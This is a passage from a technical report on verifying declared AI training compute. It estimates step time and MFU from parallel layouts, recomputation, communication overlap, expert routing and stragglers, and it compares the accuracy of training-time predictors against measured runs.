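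Without recomputation, the chips would need 6 FLOP per parameter and token and four all-reduces per layer, so the step would take 7.9 seconds and MFU would be 34%. For chips with too little memory to avoid recomputation entirely, Kundu and colleagues describe selective recomputation, which repeats only operations that need little arithmetic but produce large results. The step should then take only a little over 7.9 seconds. A verifier who knows the cluster and the model, but not the recomputation setting, could therefore misestimate MFU by about a third.

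Other details affect the step time less. Summing the gradients across all 24 copies of the model would add about 0.17 seconds at 50 GB/s. Interleaving two groups of layers per chip would shorten the step to 10.7 seconds, while five groups would lengthen it to 11.0 seconds because of the extra traffic. Attention adds almost 3% to the arithmetic, according to the more detailed count by Narayanan and colleagues.

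On the A100s, Narayanan and colleagues measured 47% of peak for this model, or about 35% after subtracting recomputation. Part of the difference from the 25% in the example probably comes from the chips. An A100's peak speed is less than a third of an H100's, so computation takes longer and communication takes up a smaller share of the step. An MFU measured on an older cluster may therefore be too high for a newer one, unless the network has improved as much as the chips.

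### The same cluster with a different layout

Suppose the developer splits each layer among four chips instead of eight and uses 16 pipeline stages instead of eight. The model, the batch, the 64 chips and the assumptions about utilization and bandwidth stay the same.

| | 8-way tensor, 8 stages | 4-way tensor, 16 stages |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 7.21 s | 7.21 s |
| Tensor traffic | 2.71 s | 1.16 s |
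| Pipeline traffic | 0.19 s | 0.19 s |
| Bubble | 0.74 s | 1.34 s |
| Whole step | 10.8 s | 9.9 s |
| MFU | 24.9% | 27.3% |

Each chip now has half as many layers, so it takes part in half as many all-reduces, and each one is slightly faster because the group is smaller. This saves more time than the larger bubble adds. The developer could do nearly 10% more training in the same number of days.

Measurements confirm that the layout affects training speed. Li and colleagues trained a 39-billion-parameter model 17% faster with four-way tensor parallelism and four pipeline stages than with eight-way tensor parallelism and two pipeline stages. The slower layout followed the advice of Narayanan and colleagues to use tensor parallelism across all the chips in a server before adding pipeline stages. In tests by Narayanan and colleagues, poor combinations of tensor and pipeline parallelism had reduced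 speed by up to half.

Narayanan and colleagues found an even larger gap for a model with 175 billion parameters on 1,536 A100s. Each chip achieved 141 TFLOP/s with tensor and pipeline parallelism, but 44 TFLOP/s with fully sharded data parallelism alone. They estimated that training on 300 billion tokens would take 23 days with the faster layout and 74 days with the slower one. After subtracting recomputation, the slower layout had an MFU of about 11%, close to what the low declaration of 9 × 10^24 FLOP implied for the cluster of 16,384 H100s.

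A modern cluster can thus be that inefficient even when its hardware works properly. But a developer would have had little reason to accept 51 extra days when different software settings could avoid them. The comparison also put sharding at a disadvantage, since developers can combine it with other kinds of parallelism.

Five years later, Fan and colleagues tested a sharded layout on a stand-in for the DeepSeek-V4-Pro model and found it 27–31% faster than a carefully tuned layout with pipeline stages. Their software requests the parameters for each matrix multiplication separately, early enough for them to arrive in time. All the authors work at Nvidia and were testing their own software, but the baseline was not weak. According to their analysis, sharding is the better choice when each chip processes many tokens at once, and tensor parallelism is better when it processes few.

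A verifier therefore can't infer the layout from the hardware and a rule of thumb. Avesani and colleagues note that technical reports on leading models often omit or inconsistently describe the parallel layout, the placement of work on the chips and the shape of the network. To use the formulas, a verifier would usually have to get t, p, d and the micro-batch size from the developer, then check that the model fits in the chips' memory with those settings.

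### Why expert traffic is only partly predictable

For mixture-of-experts models, Li and colleagues add the time for all-to-all exchanges,

T_expert = (l/2) × 6 × 2 × 2gsh / (e × B_expert),

where g is the number of sequences in the whole batch, e the number of chips that share the experts, and B_expert the effective bandwidth of the all-to-all. They assume that every second layer has experts and that each of these layers needs six exchanges, again because of recomputation. They also assume that every token goes to two experts and every chip gets an equal share of the tokens.

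A small network called the router uses each token's activations to choose the experts for that token, so nobody can know where the tokens will go until the chips have computed those activations.

Some of the traffic is still predictable. Fan and colleagues point out that a token sent to at most k experts causes at most k transfers in each direction, however many chips share the experts. The results return along the same routes as the tokens, and the backward pass reuses those routes. When Li and colleagues measured the four exchanges in one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the first was enough to predict the other three.

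The balance between chips is harder to predict. Li and colleagues saw the traffic become more even over the first 500 steps, as the training method was designed to make it. The average volume also rose, because their router could send each token to one or two experts and increasingly sent it to two. Mouzouni (2026) found in *Three Phases of Expert Routing* that balance does not improve steadily, because early training favours even loads and late training favours prediction quality. A verifier who times only a few hundred steps at the start could therefore get the wrong speed for the rest of the run.

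Uneven routing slows training because every expert layer must wait for its slowest chip. In *TopoEP*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model whose router chooses 8 of 128 experts for each token. On average, the busiest expert in a layer received about seven times the mean load. From one micro-batch to the next, 16–20% of the eight busiest experts changed. The test texts were either all mathematics or all code, which may have made the loads less even than a mixed batch would have.

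The load varies less between chips than between experts, because a chip usually holds several experts. If a chip holds eight, and one has seven times the mean load while the others are near average, the chip's total load is about 1.7 times the mean for a chip. *Balanced and Elastic End-to-end Training of Dynamic LLMs* (2025) reports much lower imbalances, of up to 25% for Mixtral 8×7B and up to 8% per layer for a smaller model that used DeepSeek's balancing method.

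Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume perfectly balanced routing in their calculations, which they call optimistic. This assumption gives a verifier the shortest plausible step time, which helps detect declarations of too much compute. A developer who declared too little could still claim that uneven routing slowed the run.

The developer's settings can narrow this uncertainty. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes several ways to balance the experts, including penalizing uneven routing during training and dropping surplus tokens. Megatron Core can also convert the varying number of tokens per expert into fixed sizes. If a developer used fixed sizes throughout, the verifier could calculate the experts' computation almost as reliably as a dense model's.

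### Communication in production

Li and colleagues obtained traffic records for five neural networks from a partner company, which trained them on 384 to 1,664 GPUs. Communication took up to 20%, 27%, 43%, 53% and 55% of the step, depending on the network. Li and colleagues do not name the networks, so an outsider can't compare these shares with the formulas. In the 145-billion-parameter example, communication takes 27% of the step with eight-way tensor parallelism and 14% with four-way.

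Liao and colleagues report training Mixtral 8×7B on 128 Nvidia H800 chips in a production data centre, with a 400-gigabit network card for each chip. The all-to-all exchanges alone took 33–55% of the training step.

These shares limit the MFU a run could have reached if the chips waited during all communication. At a μ of 50%, and with no bubble or recomputation, a run that spends 20% of its time communicating has an MFU of 40%, and one that spends 55% has an MFU of about 22%. If μ was 50% and the chips recomputed the whole forward pass, the declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP implies that they spent less than 30% of the time computing and more than 70% waiting. That is a larger share than communication took in any of the five production models, though a large pipeline bubble could account for some of the difference. Chips can also compute while data is in transit, in which case a communication share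 of 55% keeps them waiting for less than 55% of the time.

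## Communication hidden behind computation

A chip can calculate while it sends and receives data. An Nvidia GPU has many processor units, called streaming multiprocessors, and software submits work to them in queues called streams. Operations in the same stream run in order. Operations in different streams can run at the same time if they don't need each other's results and the chip has resources to spare, according to UW SyFI's *Introducing Piper* (2026), which presents a system for programming training schedules. Training software therefore puts calculations in one stream and data transfers in another.

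### Which exchanges can overlap

In data parallelism, the backward pass starts at the last layer, so that layer's gradients are ready while the chip still has to process all the earlier layers. The copies of the model can start summing those gradients immediately. Software usually collects gradients into buckets before sending them. Smaller buckets can be sent sooner but use the network less efficiently.

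If the developer divides the batch into micro-batches, each chip normally sums its own gradients over all the micro-batches before exchanging them with other chips. The exchange can then overlap only with the backward pass of the last micro-batch. In the 145-billion-parameter example, that pass takes about 0.06 seconds, while summing gradients across 24 copies of the model takes 0.17 seconds, so about two thirds of the exchange would delay the first pipeline stage. Later stages finish earlier and can exchange gradients during the pipeline bubble.

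Fully sharded data parallelism allows more overlap. The next layer's parameters don't depend on the current calculation, so a chip with enough memory can fetch them ahead of time. In pipeline parallelism, a stage can send the activations of one micro-batch while it works on the next.

Li and colleagues note that tensor-parallel all-reduces typically cannot overlap with computation because the next block needs the completed sums. Developers can still overlap the two by splitting the work into independent pieces and computing one piece while the sums for another are in transit. *Characterizing Compute-Communication Overlap in GPU-Accelerated Distributed Deep Learning* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) cites a method called Domino that does this.

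In the example, a chip computes for about 1.25 milliseconds on average between tensor all-reduces, and each all-reduce takes 0.47 milliseconds. That is enough computation to hide the traffic if the developer cuts each micro-batch in two. But splitting them shrinks the messages from 50 to 25 MB, which lowers effective bandwidth, and smaller matrix multiplications tend to use the chip less efficiently.

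Expert parallelism has the same difficulty, since an expert can't start before its tokens arrive. The chip needs other tokens to work on in the meantime.

A developer can also change the training method so that chips exchange data less often. *LACCO* (2026) simulates a method in which chips compute locally for 30 steps between exchanges. Under its assumptions, 19 steps would be enough to hide the exchange completely for a model of any size, because computation and traffic both grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

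### The shortest and longest step

Leaving the pipeline bubble aside for a moment, the time of a step lies between two bounds:

max(T_comp, T_comm) ≤ T_step ≤ T_comp + T_comm.

If computation and communication overlap perfectly, a training step takes as long as the longer of the two. Without overlap, it takes the sum of their times, provided nothing else delays it. The sum is at most twice the longer time, and reaches that limit only when the two times are equal. If communication within servers can also overlap with communication between servers, T_comm in the lower bound should be only the time on the busiest connection.

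Exposed communication is the actual step time minus the time the step would take with computation alone. For a pipeline, the computation-only time includes the bubble that would remain if communication took no time.

In the example, computation takes 7.2 seconds and its bubble adds 0.5, for a computation-only time of 7.7 seconds. Without overlap, the full step takes 10.8 seconds, of which 3.1 are exposed communication. Hiding all of that communication behind computation would raise MFU from 25% to 35%, so the same cluster could do 1.4 times as much training in the same time. This 40% difference is larger than the 30% error that the European Commission allows in a declaration.

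Recomputation makes the range wider:

| | Step time | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Full recomputation, nothing hidden | 10.8 s | 25% |
| Full recomputation, all communication hidden | 7.7 s | 35% |
| No recomputation, nothing hidden | 7.9 s | 34% |
| No recomputation, all communication hidden | 5.8 s | 47% |

Two of these settings have almost the same speed for different reasons, so a verifier who measured a step of about 7.8 seconds could not tell from that alone whether the developer had hidden the communication behind computation or avoided recomputation.

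With perfect overlap, the network affects the result much less. Halving the tensor bandwidth adds 2.9 seconds to the step without overlap, but nothing to the step with full recomputation and perfect overlap. The bandwidth would have to fall from 187.5 GB/s to about 70 GB/s before communication took longer than computation.

Hiding all communication also changes which of the two layouts is faster. Four-way tensor parallelism with 16 pipeline stages was faster without overlap, but with all communication hidden it takes 8.3 seconds, against 7.7 for the other layout, because its pipeline bubble is larger.

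### Why some communication stays exposed

Much of the traffic may be hard to hide behind computation. In the example, nearly all of it is tensor-parallel traffic, so if the developer hides only the pipeline transfers, the training step falls from 10.8 to 10.6 seconds.

Overlapping communication with computation also slows the computation. Communication programs occupy some of the chip's processor units and compete with the computation for memory bandwidth. Lee and colleagues measured this on single servers with Nvidia or AMD chips, using models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Overlap made computation 18.9% slower on average and 40% slower in the worst case. Even so, running the two one after the other would have taken 10.2% longer on average than overlapping them.

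In the example, an 18.9% slowdown would lengthen the ideal step from 7.7 seconds to 9.2 seconds, with an MFU of 29%. A 40% slowdown would lengthen it to 10.8 seconds, the same as without overlap. These figures are only illustrative, because Lee and colleagues tested smaller models and did not test traffic between servers.

In the experiments, overlapping communication with computation slowed computation more in fully sharded training than in pipelines. Sharded training uses reduce-scatters, which make the chips add numbers as well as move them, while a pipeline only sends and receives data. Larger batches reduced the slowdown in sharded training, where computation grew faster than communication, but increased it in pipelines. Overlap also raised peak power consumption by up to 25%. Limiting A100 chips to 100 watts made overlapped execution take up to about twice as long.

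Software can recover some of the lost time. *Resource-aware Computation-Communication Overlap for multi-GPU ML Workloads* (2026) found that most frameworks run computation and communication as separate programs with little coordination. Adjusting their priority and share of the chip cut execution time by up to 25.5% without changing the programs.

Different exchanges can also delay each other. UW SyFI describes a mixture-of-experts model whose all-to-alls and gradient all-reduces both need the network. They compete for bandwidth if they run at the same time, and one may finish late if they take turns. Splitting the all-reduce into smaller pieces can help, but UW SyFI says the overall effect on training speed is still hard to predict.

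Timing also varies between chips. *Chopper* (2025), a tool for analysing GPU performance, showed that matrix multiplications took longer when more communication overlapped with them. For some operations, one GPU had little overlap and the operation took a steady amount of time, while overlap and duration varied on the other GPUs in the same run. The faster chips then have to wait at the next collective operation.

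These effects are hard to put into a formula. *Lagom* (2026) starts from the same two cases as the lower bound, where either computation or communication determines the total time. It then lets each operation's duration depend on what is running beside it. A change to one exchange also shifts the start of later ones, so an error early in the calculation can spread. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) call overlapped pipeline stages a major hurdle for purely analytical predictions in *Efficient Fine-Grained GPU Performance Modeling for Distributed Deep Learning of LLM*.

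### DeepSeek's DualPipe

DeepSeek designed its DualPipe schedule for V3, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 16 pipeline stages and with each layer's experts spread over 64 chips in eight servers. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), computation and communication would have taken about equally long, the case where overlap can help most.

DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another. The forward pass through a group of layers has four parts: attention, sending tokens to their experts, the experts' calculations, and returning the results. The backward pass has corresponding parts. Because the two micro-batches are independent, a chip can process one while the other's tokens are in transit.

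The schedule also splits the backward calculation. The preceding pipeline stage needs the gradients of the inputs, so the chip sends those on as soon as it can. The gradients of the parameters are less urgent, so the chip can calculate them when it would otherwise be idle.

Micro-batches enter the pipeline from both ends, so the chips can pair forward work with backward work. This requires two copies of the parameters, although *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that later work found the two-ended arrangement unnecessary.

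DualPipe also shortens the bubble. If communication is ignored and a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, with its time split equally between gradients for inputs and gradients for parameters, the formulas in DeepSeek's report give a bubble as long as 14 forward passes for 16 stages, compared with 45 in the ordinary schedule.

DeepSeek reports that DualPipe can fully hide both the all-to-all and the pipeline traffic. Hidden communication can still slow training, because it takes up 20 of the H800's 132 processor units. If computing speed is proportional to the number of units left, computation takes about 18% longer, close to the average slowdown that Lee and colleagues measured.

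*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) breaks down a 19.9-second training step on 2,048 chips. Paired forward and backward passes took 13.95 seconds, unpaired passes 3.6, the bubble 2.06 and parameter updates 0.3. If communication had doubled the length of the paired phase, the step would have taken about 34 seconds. Overlap may have made training up to 1.7 times as fast, though this figure is calculated from DeepSeek's rough ratio, not measured. The breakdown doesn't separate computing from waiting within the paired phase, so outsiders can't use it to confirm that the communication was fully hidden.

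The run's MFU was 38.9% or 43.7%, depending on how much of the attention calculation is counted. Both figures use the chip's 16-bit peak, although DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplications in 8 bits. They would be about half as high if measured against the 8-bit peak.

DeepSeek (2025) also published recordings of the schedule from a profiler, a program that logs what a chip is doing over time. It made these recordings with simulated, perfectly balanced expert routing. In real training, if a chip has too many tokens, its exchanges could take longer than the computation they are paired with.

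A schedule that hides communication well for one model may not do so for another. DeepSeek's later design in *mHC* (2025) passes more data between pipeline stages, so the company had to extend DualPipe to improve the overlap between communication and computation.

### Measurements from other runs

ByteDance's *MegaScale* (2024) reports that overlap raised MFU by 6.2 percentage points for a model with 175 billion parameters on 256 GPUs. This measured gain from better software doesn't show how much communication remained exposed.

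The production figures from Li and colleagues also don't separate hidden communication from exposed communication. For the network with a communication share of up to 55%, MFU would be about 22% if all of the communication was exposed, but could be as high as 50% if all of it was hidden.

*CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark built on recordings of AI workloads, separates hidden communication from exposed communication. For one mixture-of-experts model, the configuration with more overlap had the longer step. It spread the experts over smaller groups of chips, which created more reduce-scatter and all-gather traffic. The chips hid part of this traffic behind computation, but the added volume outweighed the benefit of the overlap. A report that 90% of communication was hidden therefore doesn't show that the run was fast. The verifier needs the exposed communication time, in seconds or as a share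 of the step.

### What to assume when the schedule is unknown

To find the most compute a cluster could have performed, the verifier should assume that communication overlaps perfectly with computation, because no real schedule with the same work and hardware can finish a step faster. In the example, assuming no overlap would cap MFU at 25%, and a developer who reached 35% and truthfully declared it would appear to have declared an impossible amount of compute.

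The verifier should also assume that the other unknown settings favour speed. In the example, perfect overlap without recomputation gives an MFU of 47%. Removing the bubble raises it to 50%, the chip's assumed speed while computing. The communication formulas lower this limit only if communication takes longer than computation. The verifier should measure computing speed with no communication running, because overlap slows computation and would make the limit too low.

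If a declaration looks suspiciously low, the verifier should instead assume that no communication overlapped with computation, since the developer can claim this. The step time is then the sum of computation, communication and pipeline bubble, which gives an MFU of 25% in the example with full recomputation. A developer whose declaration implies a lower MFU needs another explanation for the lost time, such as a slower network than assumed, uneven expert routing or faulty machines.

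## How closely predictions match measured training times

For the 145-billion-parameter model, the formulas predicted step times between 5.8 and 10.8 seconds, depending on recomputation and overlap. A verifier has to compare such predictions with real runs to know how far to trust them. Several research groups have done this, and the best predictions came within 2% of the measured time. But these groups knew exactly how the runs were configured, and a verifier may not.

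### Three kinds of predictor

Predictions from closed formulas, like those of Li and colleagues, take the least computation. The formulas need the model's dimensions, the parallel layout and a few averages, such as a chip's utilization while computing and the effective bandwidth of each connection. Calculon, a 2023 program that also uses formulas, took 1.8 milliseconds per prediction in *LM-SimBench*, a comparison of training predictors by Dong, Li and colleagues (2026).

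Fitted models use measurements instead of the averages. Zhang and colleagues timed 22 types of operation separately, including matrix multiplications and all-reduces, at many sizes. They then trained small statistical models to estimate times for the sizes in between. vTrain also uses measured times, and combines them with a graph that shows which operations must finish before others can start. In a test by Dong and colleagues, it took 25 milliseconds per prediction. Both methods first require measurements on the right type of chip.

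Simulators that follow individual messages through the network can be very slow. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *SimAI* that ASTRA-sim, an established simulator, could take a whole day to simulate one training step of GPT-3 on 128 GPUs from a recorded workload, while the real hardware takes two seconds. They built their own simulator, SimAI, at Alibaba Cloud to be faster and more precise.

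Some tools mix these approaches. *Charon* (2026) describes a ByteDance simulator that can use a formula, a fitted model or a direct measurement for each operation.

### How SimAI predicts a step time

The user gives SimAI the model, the parallel layout, the software settings and a plan of the network. SimAI runs real training software, Megatron or DeepSpeed, on a single server. It makes the software behave as if the whole cluster were present, but skips the data transfers. This produces a list of the calculations and data transfers the full run would require.

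The list doesn't show which operations have to wait for others, so SimAI adds that information. Wang and colleagues checked these dependencies against profiler recordings from a cluster of 1,024 GPUs.

To estimate computation time, SimAI breaks each block into kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs one after another, and looks up their durations in a library of measurements. To predict times for another type of GPU, SimAI converts the measured times.

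It uses parts of Nvidia's NCCL library to split each collective communication operation into individual messages. With the ring method, an all-reduce of 50 MB among eight chips becomes 14 rounds of messages of about 6 MB each. A network simulator then moves these messages through the switches packet by packet.

Finally, SimAI calculates when each operation starts and finishes. An operation starts when the operations it depends on have finished, and the step ends when the last operation finishes. If the original list omits an operation or gets a dependency wrong, even a perfect simulation of the network won't correct the result.

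### Test results

Li and colleagues tested their formulas on eight configurations of dense models with 1.5 to 145 billion parameters. They used three families of Nvidia GPUs and at most 64 chips per run. The predictions were about 95% accurate for computation time, communication time and the share of time lost to the pipeline bubble. For a mixture-of-experts model with 1.3 billion parameters, the error was 8–10%. Most of the runs had only two copies of the model, but Li and colleagues argue that the results also apply to larger clusters because data-parallel traffic took only about 1% of each step.

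Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on up to 128 GPUs. They used the supercomputers Perlmutter, which has four A100 chips per server, and Vista, which has one GH200 chip per server. The average error for a whole step was 5.0% on Perlmutter and 9.4% on Vista. Errors in the forward and backward passes stayed below 3% for the 7-billion-parameter model on Perlmutter but reached 14% for the 20-billion-parameter model, which also had the worst error for a whole step, 15%.

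Dong and colleagues tested other groups' programs, using a cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips. For six layouts of a model with 1.8 billion parameters, Calculon's average error was 8.9% and vTrain's was 1.9%.

*Charon* compares ByteDance's simulator with training runs on up to nearly ten thousand GPUs and reports errors below 3.74%. The paper gives only relative step times and does not identify the models in the largest tests, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

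In *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale*, Xi, Lao and colleagues (2026) trained three mixture-of-experts models, with 235 billion to about a trillion parameters, on 512, 1,024 and 2,048 GPUs, using two layouts for each combination of model and GPU count. Their system, PrismLLM, predicted training times with an average error of 0.58% and a maximum of 1.98%.

PrismLLM is an emulator, so it runs the real training program. It first works through every chip's share of the job on a small number of GPUs and records the order of operations. Then it runs a few of those shares at a time on real GPUs, while other GPUs stand in for the rest of the cluster and respond to their messages. Finally, it aligns the timings from these separate runs. In one test, skipping this alignment made the predicted step time about 10% too short. The method needs the developer's code and the same type of GPU, and it assumes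 that every step involves about the same work.

| Predictor | Tested by | Test | Error in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | Li and colleagues | Eight dense configurations, up to 64 chips | About 5% |
| Calculon (formulas) | Dong and colleagues | Six layouts of a small model | 8.9% |
| vTrain (measured operations) | Dong and colleagues | The same six layouts | 1.9% |
| Fitted models | Zhang and colleagues | Five configurations on each of two supercomputers | 5.0% and 9.4% |
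| Charon (mixed) | ByteDance | Up to nearly 10,000 chips | Under 3.74% |
| SimAI (simulator) | Wang and colleagues | Various runs | 1.9% |
| SimAI (simulator) | Xi and colleagues | Large mixture-of-experts runs | 77.2% |
| PrismLLM (emulator) | Xi and colleagues | 18 runs on 512 to 2,048 chips | 0.58% |

SimAI's two results differ greatly. Xi and colleagues explain that its workload description left out the pipeline bubble and some of the work mixture-of-experts models require, such as sorting tokens by expert. They had an interest in making their own system look good, but two of them had also helped build SimAI. Wang and colleagues designed SimAI for a company where more than 94% of language models were variants of GPT-3 or LLaMA. A predictor that is excellent for the models it was designed for can evidently be useless for a newer type.

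According to Dong and colleagues, ASTRA-sim's developers checked the network part of version 2.0 against measured all-reduces, which does not show how well the simulator predicts a whole training step.

### How a total can be right when its parts are wrong

Zhang and colleagues predicted some parts of the training step poorly. In one test of the 20-billion-parameter model on Vista, the predicted time was 50% too short for summing gradients and 52% too short for collecting the updated parameters, but only 9% too short for the whole step. These errors had little effect on the total because communication, apart from the tensor-parallel all-reduces, took less than 5% of the step in all their tests. If an exchange takes 5% of a step, predicting half its true time makes the predicted total only 2.5% too short.

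Tensor-parallel all-reduces took much longer overall, especially on Vista, but their predicted times there were off by less than 8%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to random delays averaging out over the many all-reduces in each step.

Errors can also cancel each other. For the 7-billion-parameter model on Perlmutter, the predicted times for the forward pass, backward pass, gradient exchange and parameter update were all too short. These four parts make up the total, yet the predicted total was 1.3% too long. The formula that combines them must have added time that the real run did not take.

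Dong and colleagues found a larger discrepancy in vTrain. Its estimate of exposed communication was off by a factor of about five (an error of 136% on a scale that ends at 200%). They attribute this to vTrain treating exchanges as sequential when they overlapped in the real runs. Calculon's times for individual matrix operations were off by 43% on the same scale, though its totals were within 9%.

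A verifier should therefore be careful about using a well-tested predictor in a new situation. Errors that cancel on one cluster may add up on another with a slower network. Accuracy also depends on which measurements the predictor is given. When Dong and colleagues supplied vTrain with measurements from ten configurations that varied all the main kinds of parallelism, its error on eight test layouts was 2.1%. With six configurations that covered only the extremes of tensor parallelism, the error on the same layouts rose to 11.8%.

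### Informed and blind predictions

In all these tests, the researchers made their predictions knowing the layout, the micro-batch size and the software settings, and they usually had measurements from the same type of chip. The tests don't show how accurate a blind prediction would be, one that starts from what an outsider might know, such as the number and type of chips, the network plan and the size of the model.

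Even the informed predictions can look more accurate than they would in a real check, because Zhang and colleagues compared them with the fastest batch in each run. This made little difference on Perlmutter, where the average batch took less than 1% longer than the fastest, but on Vista it took 5% to 108% longer. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap on Vista to its servers having only one chip each, so that every exchange between chips had to cross the network.

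The length of a training run depends on the average batch time. Compared with that average, the Vista predictions were about 32% too short on average, not 9.4%, and the worst was 56% too short. Even the average error exceeds what the European Commission allows in a declaration.

Zhang and colleagues describe their low time estimates for Vista as a conservative upper bound that reduces the risk of reserving too few resources. This seems backwards, since someone who underestimates how long a run will take will reserve too little time. A verifier who underestimates step time will overestimate how much training the cluster could have done. The verifier is then less likely to wrongly accuse a developer of declaring too much compute, but more likely to suspect an honest developer of declaring too little.

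The tests were also short. Xi and colleagues measured 85 steps for each configuration, while a large training run has many thousands. ByteDance's simulator leaves out random variation in network speed, and none of these step times includes the days a run may lose to hardware failures.

### Searching for the unknown layout

A verifier who doesn't know the layout can calculate the step time for every plausible one. The choices are limited because, in a dense run, the degrees of data, tensor and pipeline parallelism must multiply to the number of chips. The verifier discards layouts that would not fit in the chips' memory and varies the micro-batch size, recomputation and overlap for the rest.

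Formulas and fitted models can check many configurations quickly. At the speeds Dong and colleagues measured, Calculon could check 10,000 configurations in 18 seconds and vTrain in about four minutes. Testing them all on a real cluster is impractical, since *Charon* estimates that even a restricted search would take close to a million GPU-hours.

A search produces many step times. The table shows the results of a very small search, run for the 145-billion-parameter model on 64 chips with the same utilization and bandwidths as before.

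| | 8-way tensor, 8 stages | 4-way tensor, 16 stages |
|---|---|---|
| Full recomputation, nothing hidden | 10.8 s | 9.9 s |
| Full recomputation, all communication hidden | 7.7 s | 8.3 s |
| No recomputation, nothing hidden | 7.9 s | 7.4 s |
| No recomputation, all communication hidden | 5.8 s | 6.3 s |

If training lasted 60 days, these times correspond to between 8.2 × 10^22 and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A 10% error in the predicted times would widen this range to between 7.4 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The verifier could then reject a declaration of 3 × 10^23 FLOP as too high, but could not tell whether a declaration of 9 × 10^22 or 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP was correct.

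The shortest predicted time in the search gives the maximum compute. The shortest of thousands of imperfect predictions tends to be too short, so the maximum will probably be somewhat too high. An overestimate is safer than an underestimate because it protects honest developers.

Leaving out a layout that the developer could have used is more dangerous. In tests by Dong and colleagues, Calculon's memory estimates ruled out 7 of 20 configurations that had run successfully. For several configurations without recomputation, Calculon overestimated memory use by 13 to 29 GiB on chips with 64 GiB. Avoiding recomputation made training faster in every pair of configurations they compared, so a search that wrongly excludes these layouts may miss the fastest one and set the maximum too low. The same can happen if the developer used a new schedule that the search doesn't include. The limit from the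 previous section, which assumes perfect overlap and no bubble, avoids both problems but is looser.

The longest time in the search is much less useful for estimating the minimum compute, because a developer can always choose worse settings. On Perlmutter, Zhang and colleagues trained the same 20-billion-parameter model on 128 chips with two layouts and the same batch size. A batch took 9.2 seconds with four-way tensor parallelism and eight pipeline stages, but 42.5 seconds with eight-way tensor parallelism and four stages, because each tensor-parallel group then had to exchange data between servers. The slower layout had an MFU of less than 4%, even though nothing was broken.

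A single software setting can also have a large effect on training time. In one test by Xi and colleagues, a step took 5.6 seconds normally, 7.1 seconds with recomputation, and 12.0 seconds when the software kept the data for parameter updates in the servers' ordinary memory to save GPU memory.

To set a plausible minimum, the verifier has to assume that the developer looked for a reasonably fast configuration, and developers have the tools to do so. Calculon and vTrain both identified the fastest three of the six layouts in the comparison by Dong and colleagues. The formulas of Li and colleagues gave the same settings as Alpa, a program that finds them by running full training steps.

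The verifier might be able to use different chips for part of the search. Dong and colleagues measured two small models on both Ascend chips and Nvidia V100s. The rankings of configurations on the two chips agreed only moderately, but for both models, the three fastest configurations on the Ascend chips included the fastest one on the V100s.

The assumption still needs a margin, since Li and colleagues gained up to 36% in speed over the settings that Megatron's developers recommend. A developer who followed that advice in good faith could have declared correspondingly less compute for the same chips and days. A declaration that implies steps three or four times as long as the best layout allows would be much harder to explain, because the developer could have found faster layouts with a search that takes minutes.

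## Slow machines, failures and lost time

At 10.8 seconds per step, the slowest time in the 145-billion-parameter example, 100,000 steps would take 12.5 days without interruption. Real runs take longer because slow machines lengthen the steps, and because failures stop training altogether. Goodput, G, is the share of the allotted time in which the run makes progress that is kept, so

calendar time = number of steps × average step time / G.

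With a goodput of 90%, the 100,000 steps take 13.9 days.

The same correction applies to the hardware formula C = N × L × H × U. If L is the calendar length of the run, U must be MFU × G. A run with an MFU of 40% during its steps and a goodput of 90% has a U of 36%.

### Waiting for the slowest worker

In ordinary synchronous training, every worker (a GPU and the process that controls it) must contribute its gradients before any worker can start the next step. Each step therefore takes as long as the slowest worker needs.

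Suppose a worker normally takes 10 seconds per step but pauses for 2 seconds in one step out of 1,000. If n workers pause independently, the chance that at least one pauses in a given step and makes the others wait is 1 − 0.999^n.

| Workers | Chance of a pause in a step | Average delay per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.002 s |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.19 s |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.3 s |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 2.0 s |

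The pauses cost a single worker 0.02% of its speed, but they make each step of a 10,000-worker run 20% longer.

Small, ordinary variation in step times causes less delay. If step times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, the slowest of 100 workers finishes about 0.25 seconds later than average, and the slowest of 10,000 about 0.39 seconds later.

Some machines are slow all the time. *MCCL* (2026), which presents a communication library, describes network parts that run at reduced speed for thousands of steps. These are harder to detect than parts that fail outright. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, one slow GPU can slow down thousands of others. Training speed also varied by 1–2% over the day because midday heat changed the chips' clock speeds.

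### Stragglers at ByteDance

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, estimated how fast ByteDance's training jobs would have run without stragglers. They analysed 3,079 jobs from January to May 2024, each with at least 128 GPUs. By default, a profiler recorded 10% of each job's steps, logging when every forward pass, backward pass and exchange between pipeline stages or copies of the model started and ended.

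Without stragglers, operations of the same type should take equally long, so Lin and colleagues gave each type a single duration. They used the average for computation and the median for data transfers, because a few very long transfers would have distorted the average. A simulator then replayed the job with these durations, starting each operation when the ones it depended on had finished. The slowdown S is the job's time with the original durations divided by its time with the equalized ones, and the wasted share of GPU-hours is 1 − 1/S.

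In the study, 42.5% of the jobs were at least 10% slower than they would have been without stragglers. More than a tenth of the jobs wasted at least 21.3% of their GPU-hours, and about 1% wasted at least 45%. Across all the jobs, stragglers wasted 10.4% of GPU-hours. To test the method, the researchers deliberately slowed one worker in a small job. The measured slowdowns were 1.16, 1.40 and 2.03, and the simulator's estimates were 1.21, 1.42 and 1.98.

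Faulty machines were seldom the main cause. They explained more than half of the slowdown in only 1.7% of straggling jobs, though those jobs were about three times slower than they should have been. Three other causes were more common:

- The last pipeline stage also calculates the prediction error, so it has more work than the others if every stage has the same number of layers. It caused at least half of the slowdown in 39.3% of jobs.
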